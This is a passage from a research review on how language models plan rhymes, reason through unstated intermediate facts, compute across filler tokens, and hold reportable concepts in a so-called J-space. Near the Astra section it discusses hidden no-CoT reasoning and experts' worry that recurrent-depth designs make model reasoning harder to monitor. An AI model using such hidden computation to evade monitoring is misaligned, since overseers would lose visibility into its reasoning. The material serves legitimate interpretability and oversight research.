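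The same argument applies to steering strength, since patching has no strength to set. Ma and Rui also repeated their experiment with steering vectors and found the same pattern. Steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85–95% of cases across about ten layers of Gemma 3 27B, but had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

Steering strength affects comparisons of how well steering works. In Jacopin's experiments, the best strength differed by a factor of 25 between combinations of model and transcoder. Jacopin also objects that Maar and colleagues use the same multiplier for all their vectors, although the vectors' lengths range from 4.0 in one Llama model to 116.1 in a Gemma model. This objection is only partly convincing, because each vector is an average difference between hidden states, and hidden states can differ in scale between models. The vector's length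 relative to that of the hidden state would better measure how strongly the researchers steered each model.

Experiments on larger open models could settle more of this, but there seem to be no newer ones that alter hidden states while a model writes a couplet. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (October 2026) counts rhymes in poems by open models such as Gemma 3 27B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Of the models compared, Gemma 3 27B used the most distinct pairs of rhyming words at most two lines apart (20,077), and Qwen3 4B used the fewest (9,817). A large stock of rhymes could make planning more useful, but a model with one can still choose each rhyme at the last moment.

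### Checks for a new study

The disagreements point to several checks that would make another couplet experiment easier to interpret:

1. **Patch the rhyme word and the line break separately.** Replacing the rhyme word should change the ending and so confirm that the method works. A hidden state from a poem with the same rhyme should leave the ending's sound alone, and one from an unrelated sentence should not produce the target rhyme.
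2. **Have the model write the whole line.** If the prompt stops just before the rhyme, an intervention can change the next word directly. Researchers should also count separately any line in which the injected word appears before the end.
3. **Run both tests of backward planning on the same couplets.** The model should supply the last word with and without the first line, and with and without steering, after both the original middle and the new one. Results for each couplet would reveal whether strong steering hides a difference.
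4. **Separate sound from topic and from particular words.** First lines on the same topics should appear in every rhyme family. Steering from "night" to "light" can then test for a planned word, because the rhyme stays the same.
5. **Test when the model uses the rhyme.** Researchers could block attention from the middle of the second line to the end of the first, but allow it at the last word. If the middle then suits the ending less well, the model was using the rhyme before it was due.
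6. **Report a range of strengths and the smallest effect the study could detect.** The report should give probabilities with and without the intervention, because a thousandfold increase can still leave a word very unlikely. Researchers should choose the layer and strength on different couplets from those they use for the final result.
7. **Use many first lines and compare related models.** Twenty samples from one prompt say little about other prompts. Gemma 3 12B and 27B would be a useful pair, because they belong to the same family and only the larger one appears to use the line break.

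## Answering through an unspoken intermediate fact

The couplet experiments look for an internal representation of a word that the model will write later, but models can also compute things they never write. When a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the answer depends on Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning. Each fact is a hop (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin), and the reasoning is latent because the model writes only the final result. Like planning, it requires computation that the text does not show, but the intermediate fact need not be about anything the model will write later.

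### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used this prompt as their introductory example for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their attribution graph, built the same way as the one for the couplet, contains two routes to the answer. On the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The shorter route leads directly from Dallas to "Austin". Because both routes give the same answer, one cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model used the intermediate fact.

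The researchers therefore suppressed parts of the longer route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model wrote something that was not a capital. So the model represented the state and the task of naming a capital at least partly separately.

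In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must have applied "capital of" to whichever state its internal activations represented.

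Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but some of these swaps required stronger steering. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt activates. The earlier concern about steering strength applies here too. The experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer through an intermediate fact, but not how much this route normally contributes compared with the shorter one.

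### How to test for an intermediate fact

A sound test has four steps, though most studies carry out only some of them:

1. Ask for each fact separately. If a model doesn't know who performed "Imagine", its failure to name the performer's spouse reveals nothing about how it combines facts.
2. Exclude shortcuts. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked each question with a part missing. They discarded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if a model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".
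3. Find the intermediate fact in the hidden states, here John Lennon. Biran and colleagues inserted a hidden state into a different prompt, one that leads the model to describe whatever the state represents. This technique is called Patchscopes.
4. Replace the intermediate and check that the answer changes to match, as in the swap from Texas to California.

The second step is the hardest because deleting part of a question catches only some guesses, and the complete answer may still have appeared in the model's training text. Researchers can reduce this risk by inventing the facts, or by excluding questions where the first name mentioned and the answer might occur together in that text.

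### Early evidence from open models

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer, Stevie Wonder, is the unstated intermediate. To test whether the models identified him, the researchers converted the hidden state at the end of the song title directly into next-token scores and checked whether "Stevie" scored higher than when the prompt named another song, such as "Thriller". It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

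For the second hop, they changed the hidden state $h$ slightly in the direction that most increases this measure of recall, $R$:

$$\hat h = h+\alpha\,\nabla R(h).$$

Here $\nabla R(h)$ is that direction and $\alpha$ is the size of the change. If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, its predictions should move closer to those it makes after the prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They moved closer in about 60% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance.

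The two tests succeeded together on about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. This overlap, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign of multi-hop reasoning, is weak evidence for it, because two unrelated events with probabilities of 70% and 60% would coincide in $0.7\times0.6=42\%$ of cases. The tests also count only whether a score moved in the right direction, not by how much. The results were much better for some types of question, and up to 23% of the types passed a stricter threshold. The first hop became more reliable with model size, rising from 71% at 7 billion parameters to 78% at 70 billion, but the second hop did not.

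A follow-up by some of the same researchers excluded questions if the first entity named and the answer might have appeared together in training. One of the remaining questions asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. When the best models knew the separate facts, they answered about 80% of questions correctly if the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year.

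Biran and colleagues looked for where each hop happens. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they could decode the intermediate at the end of the first description ("the performer of Imagine") in 41–78% of cases, usually from early layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. On questions that the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, for example, the intermediate first appeared at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17.

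This order may explain why models fail on questions even when they have learned both facts. If a model identifies John Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge about his spouse. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same prompt, giving the model a second pass through the layers in between. This "back-patching" corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. The researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so these figures show how often a second pass could help, not how accurate a usable method would be.

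Models can also fail because the intermediate competes with the answer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In 568 cases where all three entities were people with known names, they compared the correct answer (Leopold) with two wrong ones. The model ranked the correct answer highest in 52.3% of cases and the intermediate (Mozart's mother, Maria) highest in 42.4%. By the time the last position retrieved information about Maria, few layers remained to turn it into Leopold, so the information mostly promoted "Maria" itself.

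### What a model needs from its training

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by teaching models invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents. They could succeed if the two facts shared a document, or if one of them was a real fact the model already knew. In the latter case, a model might learn an invented person's favourite programming language and then name that language's creator.

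Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch to find out how much practice they need. Their larger dataset contained 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The models read every individual fact, along with a sample of questions that combined facts, and the researchers then tested them on new combinations:

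| Hops | Training questions needed for over 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 |

The smallest amount of training data that worked grew tenfold with each hop, mainly because the number of possible questions grows with each hop. With 20 relations, there are $20^k$ ways to combine $k$ hops, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Introducing short questions before long ones also reduced the data needed, but the amount still grew with each hop.

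The models also need enough layers. Probes and activation patching showed that the trained model retrieved the intermediate facts one after another, from shallow to deep layers. Yao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the depth required for this kind of lookup grows linearly with the number of hops.

Learning to combine facts about some people does not necessarily help a model combine facts about others. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, some of whom also appeared in text that combined facts about them, such as the birthday of a person's friend. For these people, the best mixture of training text raised accuracy on two-hop questions to 76%, even where the final training stage contained no questions about them. For everyone else, accuracy stayed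 at 1–2% under all conditions, although the models could recall up to 97% of the single facts about them.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to text combining the facts is necessary, and that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method. They tested only two relations between people, in models with at most 774 million parameters, so their results may not apply to frontier models. The results also seem to conflict with the finding that models can combine an invented fact with a real one. But the people without exposure in this study were linked only to one another, so the intermediate person had never appeared in combined text either. A real intermediate, such as a well-known programming language, would have appeared in many such texts. Perhaps exposure matters more for the intermediate than for the person in the question.

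### Hops out of order

If models look up one fact after another, the intermediate fact should become decodable in earlier layers than the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. Two-hop questions followed the expected order. In Llama 3, the intermediate fact first appeared around layer 5 on average, at the end of the name in the question, and the answer around layer 10, at the last token. But on four-hop questions, the answer appeared around layer 4 and the first intermediate fact around layer 6.

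A model that had to complete each hop in turn to reach the answer could not produce this order. Liu and colleagues propose instead that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. They found that this early recall, which works like an intuition about the answer, has a stronger effect in weaker models and on longer questions.

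Despite this result, the models may still use the intermediates. The end of a long question often reveals what kind of answer it requires, such as a capital or a language, and a model can guess a likely answer before it has worked out the rest. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the facts were random, so the models could not guess this way, and the hops did follow the order of the layers. Models trained on ordinary text may both guess and work through the hops, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku had a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. Researchers therefore cannot establish the order of the computation from decodability alone.

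### Computing across filler tokens

A model can use more than one token position to compute an answer even when it writes no reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler, such as dots or a counting sequence, between a question and its answer. The filler contains no information about the question, but each extra token gives the network another position at which to process the question. When the task was to add a given number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, the open model DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question did not help.

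The researchers then decoded the hidden states at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In wrong answers, the two numbers were usually still decodable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them. (Another decoding method, the Jacobian lens, located these values at the same layers and positions.)

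To test whether the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that had the same number to add but different facts. They replaced the information available to later tokens from one question's filler positions with the corresponding information from the other question. The other question's answer rose from about rank 96 among the possible next tokens to rank 11, and became the model's answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore causally affect the answer, though the model could evidently still draw on the original question.

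In the equations task, the decoded intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as without filler, but were spread over more positions. This did not look like silent written reasoning, because when the model wrote its reasoning out, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

### Frontier models without written reasoning

Recent models are much better at such questions than 2024 models were. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, constructed questions from real facts that texts seldom mention together. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model must go from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon. A model that always guessed the most common answer would score below 5%.

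| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with the help of filler that counts from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly and instead counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning still went unreported.

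OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani tested it against GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 new prompts, telling both models to answer immediately, and the software interface reported no reasoning tokens. Several prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor gave their name to a city's airport. Subramani described the city in increasingly indirect ways:

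| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

All four questions have the same answer, so a general tendency to guess that element cannot explain why Astra's accuracy fell. The last step adds only the well-known fact that Einstein was born in Ulm, yet accuracy dropped from 62% to 20%. This suggests that the length of the chain, as well as the obscurity of the facts, made the questions harder. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. These are informal estimates from a small set of questions, and nobody has checked whether Astra computes every intermediate fact.

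A broader measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes correctly half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing, and estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon at about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes on tasks from the same collection. The range is wide because the benchmarks were almost too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on 10 of 37. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028.

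Thirty minutes of human work does not correspond to any particular number of hidden steps. People may need a long time for something that a model can recall or compute in parallel. Subramani notes that Astra still fails on chains of facts that a person who knew the facts could follow in under two minutes.

One possible reason for the improvement is Astra's architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that the model passes hidden states through some of the same layers more than once, a design called recurrent depth. This would give it repeated access to facts stored in early layers, much as back-patching did in Biran and colleagues' experiment. Subramani considers this explanation plausible, but Raschka calls the architectural details rumours, and outsiders cannot inspect the model to test whether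 the repeated layers caused the improvement.

The safety experts in Kahn's article worry that such designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company is committed to keeping written reasoning interpretable. The filler experiments are somewhat reassuring, because Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate values from hidden states alone with 82–94% accuracy, using another language model to interpret the decoded tokens. But their tasks had a few clearly defined values, and a monitor would not usually know what kind of value to look for.

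### Why an intermediate fact is not a plan

The representation of Texas in the Dallas example does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. The model never has to write "Texas", and "Austin" is the next token, so there are no words in between that could prepare for it. Even a chain of ten hops would not meet the conditions if it only produced the next token. Latent multi-hop reasoning is good evidence that models can carry out several dependent steps without writing them down. A model needs this ability to work out an elaborate plan internally, but it can have the ability without using it to plan.

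A delay between the intermediate fact and the answer doesn't make the fact a plan either. In the filler experiments, a number that the model recalled at an early dot could influence the answer many tokens later. But the dots were fixed in advance, and the sum became decodable only just before the model had to write it. The model had prepared inputs for the answer, like the stored sines in Wu and colleagues' artificial task, without first settling on an answer and then working toward it.

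An intermediate is also a plan when it is something the model will go on to write and its representation helps bring that about. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model reaches "an" in two hops, from the description to "accountant" and from "accountant" to "an", and then writes "accountant". If the model were asked only which article belongs before the name of that profession, it could take the same steps and write "an", but "accountant" would not be a plan because the answer would end there. In the rabbit couplet, "rabbit" is both an intermediate step toward the word "like" and the word that ends the line.

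The case is harder to classify if the model answers the Dallas question with "Austin, Texas". Texas is then both the intermediate fact and a later word in the answer, and replacing its representation with California's would probably produce "Sacramento, California". The model could give this answer without planning, because "Austin" is correct whatever follows it, and a model that has just written "Austin," can add "Texas" without having prepared it. Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, read literally, might still count this as planning, since the representation of Texas leads to "Austin", which in turn makes "Texas" a natural continuation.

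Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by replacing the model's representation of Texas with one of California before it answers, but making it continue from "Austin," anyway. If it then wrote "California", the early representation would have influenced the later word directly. If it wrote "Texas", that would suggest the model had used the representation only to find the capital.

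## Whether a planned word is available for report

A model could plan a rhyme without being able to report the planned word. The fourth of the five claims about planning is that the model can report the word, and that its report depends on the same representation that guides the line. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic tested a precondition for this claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed a method for finding representations that a model could put into words, and found a planned rhyme among them.

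### The Jacobian lens

The method translates a hidden state into a list of words. An older method, the logit lens, converts a hidden state directly into token scores. Yang and colleagues used it to look for "Stevie". The logit lens works well in late layers, but its output is mostly noise in earlier layers, which can represent the same concepts along different directions.

To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to a hidden state affects the hidden states after the last layer. On one prompt, these effects form a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each number of the final hidden state for a slight change in each number of the earlier one. They averaged this matrix over many positions and texts:

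$$J_\ell=\left\langle \frac{\partial h_u^{(L)}}{\partial h_s^{(\ell)}}\right\rangle_{u\ge s}.$$

Here $h_s^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at position $s$, and $h_u^{(L)}$ is the one after the last layer, $L$, at the same position or a later one. The angle brackets stand for the average over such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

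$$\text{lens}\big(h_s^{(\ell)}\big)=\text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{norm}\big(J_\ell\,h_s^{(\ell)}\big)\Big).$$

The function norm rescales the vector, $W_U$ is the matrix the network uses to turn final hidden states into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

The readout consists of the tokens with the highest probabilities. If "fight" comes first, the content of this hidden state would, on average across many texts, push the model toward writing "fight" either immediately or later, but the model is not necessarily about to write it. Averaging matters because a direction could promote "fight" on a single prompt for reasons peculiar to that text.

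Including later positions makes the lens suitable for studying plans, since a planned word is by definition not the next one. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, attributes most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions. His comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited.

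Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with the tuned lens, which learns a separate map at each layer to predict the model's output. The tuned lens predicts the next token best, but for that reason it tends to skip intermediate steps. On a set of poems where the next token was only a line break, it recovered almost none of the planned rhymes. The J-lens did substantially better than either alternative.

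### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, the direction that disposes the model to write that token. To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each vector a hidden state contains and exchange the two amounts:

$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad \tilde h=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

The columns of $V$ are the vectors for the old and new words, its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ computes the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. In an invented example, a hidden state contains 3 units of "fight" and 0.5 of "light". After the swap it contains 0.5 of "fight" and 3 of "light", and the rest stays the same. This partly answers the earlier concern about steering strength, because the model's representation of the old word sets the amount of the new one. In some experiments, however, the researchers doubled the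 strength.

They applied the swap to a couplet that begins:

> The soldier marched into the night,

At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model completed the line as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended with "morning light".

Both endings rhyme with "night", so a change in the planned sound cannot explain the result. Most of the evidence from open models concerned whole rhyme families, while this example concerns specific words. The word before the ending also changed to suit the new ending, as backward planning requires. Nanda also takes this as evidence that the model works out which word would naturally come before the ending.

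It is still only one example, and the paper gives no success rate for rhyme swaps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that swapping the planned word changes the whole line, but in the published example only the last two words change. The researchers made the swap at every token position, so part of the effect could come from the position just before "morning", where a representation of "light" might favour "morning" by simple association. Making the swap at one token at a time, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the "rabbit" couplet, would test this.

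The readout alone would be weak evidence of a plan. After the model read a list containing only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A line about a soldier could likewise bring up "fight" even if the model had not chosen it as an ending. The effect of the swap on "coming" makes planning the more likely explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues also revisited the "rabbit" couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. They gave an AI investigator access to J-lens readouts and asked it to assess four claims about the model's planning. It did about as well as an investigator that used natural-language autoencoders, a more compute-intensive method that describes hidden states in sentences. The correct answers came from an earlier study with those autoencoders, so the result mainly shows that the two methods give similar results.

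### Intermediate facts and sums

The lens selects directions for their effect on what the model writes, so changing them would be expected to change the model's words. This doesn't guarantee that the network also computes with them, so the researchers tested this with questions such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

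Across 50 two-hop questions, the researchers replaced the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind, such as another animal. The answer that fit the new concept became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap could also succeed if the vector for "ant" happened to contain some of the vector for "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate concepts should work at the same depth as swapping the answers. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

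Nanda replicated the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but reports that on some prompts the two kinds of swap worked about equally well. He thinks the model may skip the intermediate step on those prompts. A question about the capital of the country that makes champagne could activate a general representation of French things, which the model combines with the idea of a capital to get "Paris" without identifying France as a separate step.

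Arithmetic provides clearer evidence of separate steps. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. The lens's top-ranked number was 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 in the last few layers. Interventions confirmed this order. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around 71% depth, and replacing 42 only at around 79%. The interventions matter because Liu and colleagues had found that the order in which facts become decodable can be misleading.

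In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also replaced different intermediate results with 63. Replacing 42 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). A vector that only pushed the model toward one answer could not have had both effects. But swapping the 4 or the 17 did almost nothing, so the first addition seems to happen in a form that the lens does not capture.

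### Which part of a concept the model reports

For a planned rhyme, the important question is whether the model can use these vectors when someone asks what it has in mind. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby.

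They then checked whether other representations of the same concept would work just as well. For each concept, they took the average hidden state before the model's reply to a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into the best approximation they could build by adding up 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. J-space is their term for the set of points that such small combinations can reach. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance.

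They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps:

| What they swapped | New concept among the model's five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Single J-lens vectors | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens amounts fixed in every layer, the remainder had no effect. The small effect it had without this control must therefore have come from later layers translating it into the J-space. This is good evidence that a small part of a concept's representation makes it available for report. However, the figures overstate how often the model would give the word as its answer, because they count any word among the five most likely answers.

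Two-hop questions produced a similar but less extreme result. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

Another experiment introduced the content before the model had to report it, as would happen with a plan. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" while the model was reading this message. When the model later had to name the thought, it named the injected concept in most trials, and it did not write the word elsewhere in the response. The content could evidently stay out of the response until the model had a reason to report it.

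Attention carries this content from the message to the report. The researchers identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best at copying J-lens vectors between positions. Switching these heads off lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

The model can also keep such content active while writing something else. When Gurnee and colleagues asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, it showed "nine" and then "seven". A planned rhyme would similarly have to stay active while the model writes other words.

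### What survives without the J-space

To test which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, over a range of middle layers. They kept the vector for any token already among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply stop the model from writing that token.

Even with removal over the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judgements of sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to near zero, and its scores for writing sonnets, translating and summarising fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed. On maths problems, removal did much less harm when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

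The result for sonnets is what we would expect if planned rhymes are in the J-space. A rhyme several words away would usually not be among the most likely next tokens, so the procedure would remove it. But the procedure would also remove the poem's topic and any other active concept, which could make a sonnet worse even if its rhymes were unaffected. Scoring the rhymes separately from the poem's overall quality would help distinguish the two explanations.

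In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, their contribution to the invited commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggested further tests based on research into human consciousness. One suggestion led to an experiment using sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence starting with "violin" always ended with "river". Dehaene and Naccache describe preliminary results in which removing the J-space made it harder for the model to complete sequences with longer gaps, but not those with no gap. Retaining a planned word across a line of verse may also depend on the J-space.

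Some information guides the model's writing without passing through the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

In a text with lines of similar length, the model broke its own lines at about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the lens showed numbers and the model answered 46. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

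The line-length experiment implies that a model could follow a well-practised plan that never appears in the J-space, so an empty readout would not show that there was no plan. A question can also bring information into the J-space that was not there before, so if a model correctly names its planned rhyme, that rhyme may have become reportable only because someone asked.

### The comparison with a global workspace

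Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the human brain. In this theory, many specialised processes work largely independently and without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The researchers take no position on whether language models have subjective experiences.

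Several findings besides those on report and reasoning support the comparison. The J-space has coherent content only in a band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. Around 25 J-lens vectors are active there at a time, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in hidden states. MLPs amplify these vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which suggests many parts of the network read them.

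The model can also use one vector to answer different questions. The same swap from France to China changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But the model did not use all concepts so flexibly. Swaps changed the answer in 42 of 48 trials about countries, but in none of the 48 about numbers unless the researchers increased the strength of the swap.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the study a landmark but point out several differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and the first draft of the study did not show this for the J-space. Anthropic's team then gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later layers represented only one of the two countries.

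Dehaene and Naccache were also surprised that the J-space could hold 25 concepts, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. Further experiments suggested that many of the 25 are facets of the same idea, and that the J-space holds only about six unrelated words at once. Unlike a person, the model also has no body, no lasting memories of past conversations, and none of the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain, so Dehaene and Naccache think it probably has no sense of a continuous self.

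Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims that people can confuse when they use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for reasoning and report. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms, and the strongest is that this stream works like the workspace in the neuroscientific theory. They find strong support for the first claim but are not yet convinced of the second.

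If the J-space is a unified stream, a rhyme that guides the next few words should also be available to whatever part of the network answers questions. If it is only a collection of representations that share some properties, the mechanism that writes verse might use a rhyme that the mechanism for answering questions cannot access. The attention heads that copy many J-lens vectors are some evidence for shared mechanisms, but Butlin and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive.

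Nanda is persuaded that models have an internal working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens usefully approximates it, but he takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there, and he thinks these errors matter more for interventions than for readouts.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. Some readouts make no sense to them, and they do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They studied mainly large commercial models and cannot say how the J-space changes with size, so the results may not apply to the small open models that other researchers used to study couplets. Outsiders can investigate this more easily than they could the "rabbit" result, because the code and prompts are public and Neuronpedia hosts the lens for several open models.

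The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. It can show the fragment "black" where the model represents "blackmail", and a planned rhyme that spans several tokens might not be recognisable. To get around this, the researchers built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each word, and averaged the hidden states just before the word would appear. This method handled longer words much better, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

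### Asking for the word in the middle of a line

Gurnee and colleagues never stopped a model partway through a line to ask which word it was planning to write. Their results make it plausible that the model could have answered, because "fight" was in the J-space before the model wrote it, and the model could report other concepts represented in the same format. But the sport, the implanted thought and the rhyme come from separate experiments.

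A model can't always report what a probe can decode, as Dong and colleagues found with answer length. A planned rhyme may be easier to report than a length because it is already a word, but an experiment is still needed to find out whether models can report it.

The simplest version of the test would stop the model at the line break in the soldier's couplet and ask for the last word of the next line. As with "rabbit", a correct answer would be weak evidence that the model can report its plan, because it could guess the word from the first line. Researchers could instead replace "fight" with "light" in the model's internal state at the line break, remove the intervention before asking the question, and see whether the answer changes. If they left the intervention on, it could force the word "light" into the answer. In a second run without the question, the same replacement should make the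 next line end on "light". If both the answer and the line changed, the report would depend on a representation that also guides the writing.

Success would establish the fourth claim but would not show that the model takes the word as its own plan. In the "lightning" experiment, the model reported a concept that the researchers had inserted, so it can report content that it did not choose. The lens also lists active concepts without showing how they relate, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. "Fight" in a readout could be a word the model plans to write, a likely ending to someone else's poem, or a concept associated with soldiers.

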